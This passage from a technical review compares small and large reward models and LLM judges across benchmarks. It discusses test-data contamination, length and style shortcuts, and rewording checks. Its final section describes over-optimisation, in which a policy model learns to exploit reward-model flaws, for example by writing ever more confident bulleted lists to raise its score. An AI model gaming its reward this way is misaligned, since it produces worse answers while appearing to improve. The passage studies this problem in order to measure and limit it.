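$$\text{gain from exposure} \approx (a_{\text{matched}} - a_{\text{unmatched}}) - (c_{\text{matched}} - c_{\text{unmatched}})$$

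Suppose the model scores 95% on matched items and 90% on the rest, while the control scores 88% and 86%. The estimated gain on the matched items is the difference between the two gaps, 5 − 2 = 3 points. Lambert published the list of overlapping prompts, so anyone can run this test on the original Skywork models.

### High scores that don't carry over

By 2025, Skywork's models and data were widely used. The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data. Those 16 entries are not independent evidence that small reward models judge well, because a flaw in the shared data could affect them all.

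The team compared the RewardBench scores of 31 open reward models with their scores on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results elsewhere sometimes improved, sometimes got worse and sometimes stayed the same. Here are five of the models, with averages calculated from the team's figures for RewardBench 2, both parts of PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

| Model | RewardBench | Average of six newer tests |
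|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 93.1 | 64.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 60.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |

The smaller QRM-Gemma-2-27B matched INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4 on RewardBench 2. On PPE's human votes, however, it scored 52.3, barely above guessing, while INF-ORM scored 64.2. A score that low could also mean that the team ran the model incorrectly. Until someone explains the gap, there isn't enough evidence to say that QRM-Gemma matches INF-ORM as a generalist.

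Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for their own. They saw this as a possible sign that some developers had fitted their models to the first version. In the Skywork team's results, the correlation works out at about 0.87 for 24 scalar models from other developers. A lower correlation doesn't prove fitting, because correlation also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread.

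Among the same 24 models, RewardBench scores had almost no correlation with accuracy on PPE's human votes (−0.03, or 0.17 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B), so a model's rank on RewardBench was little help in judging how well it predicted what users like. This doesn't prove that test data leaked, since RewardBench mostly measures correctness and the votes measure preference.

Pairs of models with nearly equal scores on an old benchmark can be more informative. ArmoRM and InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 90.4 and 90.2 on RewardBench, but 66.5 and 56.3 on RewardBench 2. Comparing scores by domain can help explain such a gap. If the weaker model falls behind only in domains the old benchmark lacked, it probably has a real weakness there. If it also falls behind in domains both versions cover, its old score may have been too high.

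### Length and style

A model that prefers longer answers can do well on any benchmark where the correct answer is usually the longer one. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the correct response is longer, and let $a_L$ and $a_S$ be the model's accuracy when the correct response is longer and shorter. Its overall accuracy is

$$a = q\,a_L + (1-q)\,a_S$$

If $q$ is 0.7, a model that gets 90% right when the correct response is longer and 50% when it is shorter scores 78% overall, the same as a model that gets 78% right in both cases. On a benchmark with $q = 0.5$, the first model would drop to 70% and the second would stay at 78%. An evaluator can measure $a_L$ and $a_S$ on any benchmark by splitting the pairs by whether the correct response is longer. Reporting the score of a rule that always picks the longer response also helps.

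RM-Bench has such a split built in, for formatting as well as length. Besides its hard comparisons, it has easy ones, in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and normal ones, in which the styles match. A judge that ignored style would score about the same on all three. The Skywork team gives these results:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
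| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

The older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model matches Nemotron when both responses have the same style, but scores 14 points lower when the wrong response looks better. The two Qwen3 models trained on the same data differ by less than 2 points on easy comparisons and by 15 on hard ones. A benchmark whose correct answers tend to be long and neatly formatted would therefore make the smallest model look almost as good as one 13 times its size.

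Evaluators can also look for shortcuts by reading the critiques that generative models write. This is useful because a model choosing between only two responses can often pick the better one for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often this happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critique with one that a person had written about the same pair. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 44% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

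These percentages are rough. The method counts a critique as flawed if it differs too much from the human one, even if its reasons are sound, and the team checked the method's accuracy on only 49 examples.

### Rewording the questions

A model that has learned a benchmark's quirks should do worse when those quirks disappear. Zhilin Wang, who led the work on a dataset that Nvidia used for its reward models, tested this in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). He tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, an experimental model with the best listed score on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE's human votes. Its results seemed too good to him because it had beaten the previous best scores across benchmarks that barely correlate with one another, and Skywork had not released the training data.

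JudgeBench has 154 knowledge questions that tell the model answering them to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The instruction has nothing to do with which answer is right. Zhilin Wang deleted it from the prompts, deleted the repeated letters from the responses and scored five Skywork models again:

| Skywork model | Drop | With the repeated letters | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
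| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 13.6 | 80.5 | 66.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 5.9 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 data | 5.8 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 data | 5.5 | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

All five models lost some accuracy, so the 40M model's drop has to be compared with those of the other four. It lost over twice as much as any of them and fell behind the standard V2 model, which had trained on fewer pairs. This suggests that the extra training data taught it something specific to JudgeBench's format. However, the drops of the two V2 Llama models differ by only 14 questions, and Zhilin Wang presents the test as a hint rather than proof.

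Some of the 40M model's lead is probably real, because it also scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2, which came out only about a month before the model and uses mostly unreleased prompts. A later version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper reports a wider search for overlap, which checked responses as well as prompts and looked for shared word sequences as short as five words. A language model reviewed the new matches, and the team concluded that none was a real leak. Outsiders would need the training data to repeat that search.

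A model's score can drop on a reworded benchmark because the model is sensitive to wording, even if it has never seen the original. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues built reWordBench (2025) to measure how robust reward models are to altered inputs, and Malik and colleagues list it as a test of typos. Whatever the cause, a reward model whose output changes with irrelevant wording is an unreliable guide for training a policy model.

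### A procedure, and how far it works for closed models

The four checks below complement one another, because each can miss problems that another might catch.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't rule out | Possible with a closed LLM judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for benchmark text | which items the model was exposed to | paraphrases, and leaks in the base model's data | no |
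| Test on items newer than the model | how well it judges items it can't have seen | practice on similar items from the same source | yes, if the company gives a training cutoff |
| Reword the inputs | reliance on exact wording or format | knowledge of the underlying questions | yes |
| Compare old and new benchmarks | an unusually high score on the old one | real differences between the benchmarks | yes |

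A search for 13-word runs shared by the training data and the benchmark can't flag a 12-word prompt, while a search for shorter runs catches more stock phrases. Even with 13-word runs, the Skywork team found that about 23% of flagged samples were false alarms. These searches also miss paraphrases, and Zhilin Wang points out that they can miss a multiple-choice question if someone has shuffled the options or changed "A)" to "a.". An evaluator should search the responses as well as the prompts, read a sample of the matches, and report how many benchmark items they affect.

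**Using newer items.** Test items have to be newer than all of the model's training data, including the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues left out RewardBench, RM-Bench, PPE, JudgeBench and RMB because they were older than the base models. But they fine-tuned on the training portions of two benchmarks they kept, HelpSteer3 and LitBench. Their 32-billion-parameter model tied with OpenAI's o3 on one of those two and beat it by 2.9 points on the other. On the remaining five benchmarks, it trailed o3 by 1.2 points on average. As far as anyone knows, the test items didn't leak, but training on similar items may have helped the smaller model match the larger one.

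To check for leaked test data and shortcuts, the evaluator can reword the test items and measure how much the model's score drops. Useful changes include paraphrasing the prompt, shuffling the options and removing formatting instructions. The evaluator should decide on the changes before seeing any results, check that each correct answer is still correct, and run the same changes on several other models. The evaluator can then compare the drops item by item, with the same kind of paired test used to compare two models.

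An evaluator comparing scores on an old and a new benchmark should choose benchmarks that cover the same skills. A 20-point drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 is normal, so the evaluator should look for models that drop much further than others with similar scores on the old benchmark.

Outsiders can't search the training data of a large closed judge such as GPT-4o, or separate the items it has seen from those it hasn't. They can reword questions and compare benchmarks through the company's interface, as long as the model version stays the same. New items are the best option, though each stays new only until someone publishes it or adds it to a training set. If the closed judge did see the old benchmark, its score would usually be harder for the small model to match, so the uncertainty tends to count against the small model.

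Leaked test data is easier to find when developers publish their training data. Zhilin Wang argues that this puts honest, fully open projects at a disadvantage, and suggests that leaderboards label models by how much their developers have released. He also recommends benchmarks with private questions. Lambert's team added a flag to the RewardBench leaderboard for models known to have trained on the contaminated Skywork data, but models whose training data is secret can't be flagged this way.

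Only part of DeepSeek-GRM-27B's training data is public. That part includes Skywork's v0.2 dataset, which still overlaps with RewardBench, and MATH, which is also a source for PPE's correctness part. MATH has separate training and test problems, so an evaluator would need to check which ones DeepSeek used.

The overlap with RewardBench matters most for the comparison with the 671-billion-parameter model, because DeepSeek ran that comparison only on RewardBench. The small model had more training as a judge than the large one, so if exposure to RewardBench prompts helped at all, it probably helped the small model more. The Skywork results suggest that the effect would be slight, but even a slight effect could explain the small model's lead, which was only 0.1 points with 32 votes.

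## What comparisons across model sizes have found

Small reward models now outscore much larger dedicated reward models on most standard benchmarks, largely because of better training data. When one team trains two sizes in the same way, the larger model usually scores higher. Whether small reward models outscore large LLM judges depends on the task and on how the judge gives its scores.

### Larger dedicated reward models

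The best results for small models come from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared them with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, previously the best open reward model, on seven benchmarks. All the models in this table are pointwise Bradley-Terry models.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM, 70B | V2, Qwen3 1.7B | V2, Qwen3 8B | V2, Llama 3.1 8B |
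|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 64.2 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 78.1 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 80.0 |
| Average | 73.8 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 85.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model outscores INF-ORM, which is about 40 times its size, on average and on five of the seven benchmarks. It trails on RewardBench 2 mostly because of the Ties domain, where it scores 48.7 to INF-ORM's 86.2. On the other five domains, it averages 72.2 to INF-ORM's 74.5. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model outscores INF-ORM on all seven benchmarks, though it trails by 5 points on Ties.

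The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million of them. Over 99% of the collection contains text written by language models. Many of the original labels were unreliable, so the team spent most of its effort checking them.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered fewer than a million pairs. Human annotators labeled a "gold" set, using search engines and LLMs to check facts and code. LLMs labeled a larger "silver" set. In each round the team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. It then looked for unlabeled pairs similar to the ones that the reward model had got wrong or barely got right. If the reward model gave the correct choice a probability $p$, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

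$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer added eight new pairs, a correct answer at 60% confidence added four, and a correct answer at 90% confidence added one. LLMs labeled the new pairs after reading similar examples that people had labeled.

The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The best reward model from the first stage checked each label, and LLMs decided the cases where it disagreed. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. People who reviewed a sample of the results agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed.

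#### What the data contributed

An older Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, is also a Bradley-Terry model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It was trained on about 80,000 pairs and averages 69.1 on the seven benchmarks, 16.7 points below its successor. The architecture and size barely changed, so the new data must explain most of the gain, although some of it may reflect a closer fit to these benchmarks.

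The quality of the labels mattered more than their number. After the eight rounds of the first stage, a reward model trained on the accumulated pairs with their original labels averaged 72.2. Filtering out bad pairs raised the average to 79.0, and adding them back with their labels reversed raised it to 83.0. When LLMs and the reward model filtered the pairs without human guidance, the average was only 74.2. In another test, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outscore the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

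Changes to the training loss had much less effect. Several teams modified the loss for reward models based on Gemma-2-27B, and none of their models beat Skywork's original version on average.

The choice of base model had a large effect. With the same data, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8, Gemma-2-9B 82.8, Qwen3-8B 79.3 and Qwen2.5-7B 75.4. That range of about 10 points is wider than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the series, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a small reward model will judge.

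INF-ORM's training data was similar to Skywork's first dataset, so the comparison is between a small model with new data and a large model with old data. It supports the dedicated-model claim but not the same-method claim. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained nothing above 8 billion parameters because of the cost, and they expected a larger base model to do better.

Medium-sized generative reward models have also outscored 70-billion-parameter models. *ReasonGRM* reports an average of 83.3 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB for a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons in text before picking the better of two responses. The 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM averages 78.8, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron averages 77.1. The smaller model's lead over INF-ORM comes entirely from RM-Bench, where it scores 86.3 to INF-ORM's 70.9; INF-ORM averages about a point higher on the other two benchmarks.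 Much of the smaller model's ability also came from its base model, QwQ-32B, which scored 90.4 on RewardBench before the ReasonGRM training and 92.3 after it.

### The same method at different sizes

For scalar models, the best evidence on the same-method claim comes from Malik and colleagues, who used the best-of-four benchmark RewardBench 2. They built one pair of models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and another pair of the same sizes from Tulu 3 SFT, a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. The larger Tulu model scored 72.2 and the smaller one 68.2. The table shows how many points the larger model gained in each domain, with the smallest and largest Qwen3 models from Skywork's series for comparison.

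| Domain | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B to 70B | Tulu 3 SFT, 8B to 70B | Skywork V2 on Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +7.0 | +7.5 | +21.6 |
| Precise instruction following | −2.5 | −1.9 | +9.1 |
| Math | +8.2 | +9.9 | +5.4 |
| Safety | −1.2 | −2.9 | +9.6 |
| Focus | −4.2 | −11.1 | +17.0 |
| Ties | +11.9 | +22.5 | +38.9 |
| Average | +3.3 | +4.0 | +16.9 |

In both pairs from Malik and colleagues, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters helped with factual errors, mathematics and questions with several right answers (Ties), but not with staying on topic (Focus), safety or exact instructions. The pairs are not fully independent, since both descend from Llama 3.1, but their agreement on the direction of the effect in all six domains makes it less likely that the small model's leads on Focus and Safety were luck. Ties gained most in all three columns, so a developer who says that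 a small model matches a large one should report that domain.

These differences are no larger than those between base models. The 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct (72.8) beat the 70-billion-parameter one built on Tulu 3 SFT (72.2), although the same team trained both. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also beat the 70-billion-parameter ones in mathematics, which Malik and colleagues attribute to its base model, since Qwen's own models are strong in that subject. They published only their best run for each combination of base model and data, so a size with more runs is more likely to get a high score by chance.

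One way to compare effects over different ranges of size is to calculate the gain for each doubling of the parameter count. If a model with $N_1$ parameters scores $s_1$ and one with $N_2$ scores $s_2$, this is

$$g = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\log_2(N_2/N_1)}$$

Skywork's Qwen3 models gained less from each doubling in size as they grew. Their average score across seven benchmarks rose 2.9 points per doubling from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, 2.1 from 1.7 to 4 billion, and 1.5 from 4 to 8 billion. Malik and colleagues' two Llama models gained about 1.1 points per doubling from 8 to 70 billion, but that figure comes from RewardBench 2 alone.

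#### Generative models gain more

Wang and colleagues trained a generative reward model, RM-NLHF, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. It writes a critique comparing two responses and picks one. Training rewarded it for the right verdict, with an extra reward if its critique made the same main points as a human critique. The team also tested two other generative models, RM-R1 and RRM, which used the same base models at both sizes but had learned from the verdict alone. The averages below cover seven test sets, and the gains are calculated before rounding.

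| Generative model, pairwise | 7B | 32B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted as a judge | 52.1 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 12.8 |
| RRM | 59.0 | 70.1 | 11.1 |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 | 73.0 | 9.5 |

The paper reports an average of 64.8 for the smaller RM-NLHF model, but the model's seven scores average 63.4. Every other average in the comparison is correct.

The gap between the two sizes is widest for the base models. Each kind of training narrows it, but in these results training as a judge never closes most of it. Much of what a generative reward model gains from size was therefore already present in its base model.

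Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models benefit much more from size than scalar ones do. Their best 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 68.7, and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM scored only 71.8. The two models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't hold the method fixed. But the 3.1-point gap is close to the gaps of 3.3 and 4.0 points that Malik and colleagues found in their controlled pairs, which makes the conclusion more believable for models above 8 billion parameters.

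Scalar models below that size also gain a lot from added parameters, as the Qwen3 series shows. Generative models may need more parameters before their gains tail off. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best scalar model in this test led the best generative one by about 5 points, while the 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF led the 70-billion-parameter scalar model by about 1 point. DeepSeek explained its own model's weakness on checkable answers by saying that a generative model has to follow the reasoning it judges, and that may apply here too.

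J1, a family of generative reward models from Whitehouse and colleagues, shows a large effect of size as well. The Skywork team lists these results for its two Llama versions:

| Benchmark | J1, 8B | J1, 8B, 32 votes | J1, 70B | J1, 70B, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.7 | not listed | 93.3 | not listed |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | not listed | 82.7 | not listed |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | not listed | 60.0 | not listed |
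| PPE, human preference | 60.3 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.2 | 61.9 | 72.9 | 73.7 |

J1's results also test DeepSeek's idea that a small model can make up for its size by judging many times. On the correctness part of PPE, 32 votes raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 2.7 points, a fifth of the gap to a single judgement from the larger model. On human preference, they closed only 0.3 points of a 6.0-point gap. This suggests that voting is a weak substitute for size when the gap is wide. The gap that DeepSeek-GRM-27B closed on RewardBench was only 2.4 points.

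### Large LLM judges

Small reward models are often trained on labels from the same kind of model they are later compared with. Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, got some of its training labels from GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and other LLMs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined the verdicts of all these LLMs into a single judge, which averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 85.8 of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

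The two models had equal averages but different strengths. The combined judge did better on questions with checkable answers, leading by 6.2 points on PPE's correctness part and by 7.8 on JudgeBench. The small scalar model led by 3.8 points on both RMB and RM-Bench, and by 1.6 on human preference. It had also learned from human labels, which may explain why it outscored its teachers on matters of taste.

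Reasoning helped on JudgeBench's coding pairs and reasoning puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, got all of the coding pairs right, against 78.6% for the small model, and led by 14 points on the puzzles. The small model led by 9 points on knowledge questions, although the repeated letters in those questions may account for about half of that lead. Overall, o3-mini scored 86.2 and the small model scored 80.0.

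The team also compared the models' choices with human choices on a private test set. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, GPT-4o 74.3% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 71.0%. The small models probably had an advantage here, because the same team had defined what counted as a good label in their training data.

#### Adapting to what the user asks for

Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adjust to different requests in *RMGAP*, whereas most benchmarks treat one response as better for everybody. They had LLMs write four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 prompts, then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, for example, a short, formal response suits a request for a legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases.

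The benchmark has three measures. Pair accuracy is how often the model ranks the suitable response above an unsuitable one, and best-of-four accuracy is how often it ranks the suitable response above all three unsuitable ones. Consistency is how often the model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | How it scores | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
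|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar, one response at a time | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | LLM judge, ranks all four together | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | LLM judge, one response at a time | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | LLM judge, ranks all four together | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | LLM judge, one response at a time | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |
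| Qwen2.5-7B | LLM judge, ranks all four together | 58.23 | 36.84 | 1.64 |

The small scalar model and the 235-billion-parameter judge are equally accurate, and neither is very good, since guessing would give 50% on pairs and 25% on best of four. The scoring format matters as much as size. The large judge's accuracy on pairs fell by almost 12 points when it rated responses one at a time, about the same as the gap between it and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when both ranked all four responses together. Ties may explain part of that drop, because a pair counts as correct only if the suitable response gets a strictly higher score.

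The scalar model is far more consistent, though the measure is strict. A judge that always picks the same winner but sometimes reverses the order of the two worst responses still counts as inconsistent. Consistency is also of little use without accuracy. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a chat model that Zhou and Li used as a reward model by reading its word probabilities, was slightly more consistent than the Skywork model but got only 55.4% of pairs right.

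#### Judging for a particular person

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, went a step further and built pairs in which the better response is the one that suits a particular user. They started from 2,830 real questions, each with a list of points that the person who asked it wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered those points and one that avoided them. The scalar models scored the two responses separately, and the generative models and LLM judges compared them. These are plain averages over the benchmark's three subject areas:

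| Model | Scoring | Average |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | scalar, pointwise | 54.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar, pointwise | 70.9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | scalar, pointwise | 65.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | scalar, pointwise | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar, pointwise | 68.5 |
| RM-R1, 7B | generative, pairwise | 67.4 |
| RM-R1, 14B | generative, pairwise | 67.8 |
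| GPT-5.1 | LLM judge, pairwise | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | LLM judge, pairwise | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LLM judge, pairwise | 74.6 |

A 7-billion-parameter scalar model did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and better than GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but it had written every response in the test. Ma and colleagues conclude that more parameters don't reliably make a reward model better at judging personal preferences. The 95% margins for the scalar models are about ±3 points in each subject area, so many of these differences are too small to matter. The drop from InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version to its 20-billion-parameter version is large enough to matter.

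This is weak evidence that small models judge as well as large ones, because in the main test the models saw neither the user's history nor the list of points. Even a perfect judge would have had to guess what the user wanted, so a large model had little opportunity to use its extra ability. The models probably beat chance because the responses that suited the user better were also slightly better in general. Human raters gave those responses about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the others.

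#### The gap on standard benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared small generative reward models with recent LLMs on more familiar material. Their Mix-GRM has 8 billion parameters and picks the better of two responses. It learned to check the responses against many criteria for matters of taste, and to solve the problem first and then judge the responses against its solution for questions with a right answer.

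| Benchmark | Mix-GRM, 8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.8 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 91.1 |
| RM-Bench | 82.7 | 91.4 | 93.8 |
| RMB | 80.1 | 83.9 | 79.2 |
| PPE | 64.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Average | 79.4 | 86.4 | 87.2 |

Mix-GRM matches Gemini 3 Flash only on RMB and trails both LLMs by 7 or 8 points on average. The gap is smallest on RMB and on RewardBench, which is old and nearly saturated, and widest on RewardBench 2. Teaching the model two ways of reasoning raised its average from 76.9, the score of a version with ordinary critiques, to 79.4. That gain is about a third the size of the remaining gap. Mix-GRM was trained on only 30,000 examples, so more data might narrow the gap further.

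The small model in this comparison was not the strongest available. Zhang and colleagues included Skywork's older scalar model, which scored 76.5, but not Skywork-Reward-V2. If the two parts of PPE count as one benchmark, the V2 paper's scores for its 8-billion-parameter Llama model average 88.0 on the same five benchmarks. That would put it slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, but the comparison is rough because the two papers ran their tests separately and may have scored RewardBench 2 differently.

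Newer tests give reason to doubt that such a lead would carry over. The older scalar model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B is 16 points behind the V2 Llama model on the seven standard benchmarks, but was only 0.7 points behind on *RMGAP* (67.3 against 68.0). InternLM2-7B-Reward is over 20 points behind the V2 Llama model on the standard benchmarks but beat it on *Personalized RewardBench*, where Gemini 3 Flash also beat it by 6 points. On long research reports, the V2 model trailed Gemini 2.5 Flash by 17 points. The training data that put V2 ahead on standard benchmarks seems to have helped much less with unfamiliar kinds of judgement.

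On this evidence, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters can replace an older dedicated model with 70 billion for most everyday judging, but not yet a strong LLM judge for difficult reasoning, code or long documents. None of the LLM judges in these comparisons is newer than February 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since, so the gap on hard material may now be wider. However, developers can also use these stronger models to label training data for small reward models, which could help the small models catch up.

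## Testing the reward model in answer selection and in training

A benchmark's responses are fixed, but in training a reward model scores whatever the policy model writes, and each update changes the policy model to raise those scores. Suppose a reward model scores confident bulleted lists too highly. If a benchmark has few such lists, the reward model's accuracy barely drops. But a policy model that writes one by chance gets a high score and becomes more likely to write another, and after a few hundred updates it may write little else. A developer can't tell from an accuracy of 85% on fixed pairs how easily a policy model can find responses like those the reward model misjudged in the other 15%, or mistakes that the benchmark doesn't cover at all.

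### Over-optimisation

When the reward score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls, researchers speak of over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying people to judge every answer. They let one reward model, the gold model, stand in for human judges and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which a developer would normally never see. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

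$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy model has drifted from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and the amount of preference data it was trained on. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain is 1.4 at a drift of 2, peaks at 1.8 at a drift of 4.5, and falls to 1.3 at a drift of 8.

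Gao, Schulman and Hilton found about the same amount of over-optimisation in large and small policy models. Penalising drift raised the proxy score at a given amount of drift but didn't measurably raise the gold score.

Best-of-N selection also shifts the output away from the original model, by a KL divergence of about $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.0 for 8,192, so choosing among 16 does little to expose a reward model's weaknesses. These figures don't apply directly to training, because reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence than selection does for the same improvement.

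How far a team can safely optimise depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that a proxy reached grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This agrees with the upper limit that they derive for the gain:

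$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula $\sigma$ is the spread of gold scores among responses, $K$ is the KL divergence the team allows, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Further optimisation stops helping once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data raises that limit by only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Nobody knows $p$ for a real reward model, so a team can't calculate its stopping point and has to watch for the peak. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule only on selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, and have not yet tested it on policy models in training.

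### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Benchmark accuracy predicts answer selection fairly well. The best-of-16 experiment by Malik and colleagues used answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Across the 113 reward models, the average score of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The Factuality domain was the best predictor, and the Math domain predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. Focus and Ties predicted less well, probably because none of the seven tests requires those skills directly.

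A correlation across 113 models of very mixed quality is less useful for comparing two good ones. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues also used in training, one scored 68.5 on RewardBench 2 and another 60.0, but the second chose better answers (53.6 against 52.4). Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal when reward models picked the best of ten answers to competition mathematics problems. RM-R1's picks were right 37.7% of the time and FARE-8B's 35.2%, although FARE-8B is more than 5 points ahead on the paper's five benchmarks.

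The usefulness of such a test depends on which language model generates the answers. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were right that even a poor reward model would often pick a good one.

### Training with 17 reward models

Benchmark scores were much worse at predicting how well a reward model would work in training. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks.

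| Reward models | Number | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, data includes Tulu's | 9 | 76.2–85.9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor scorers | 3 | 21.9–67.9 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, Skywork data only | 2 | 87.1–88.3 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 88.6–89.3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

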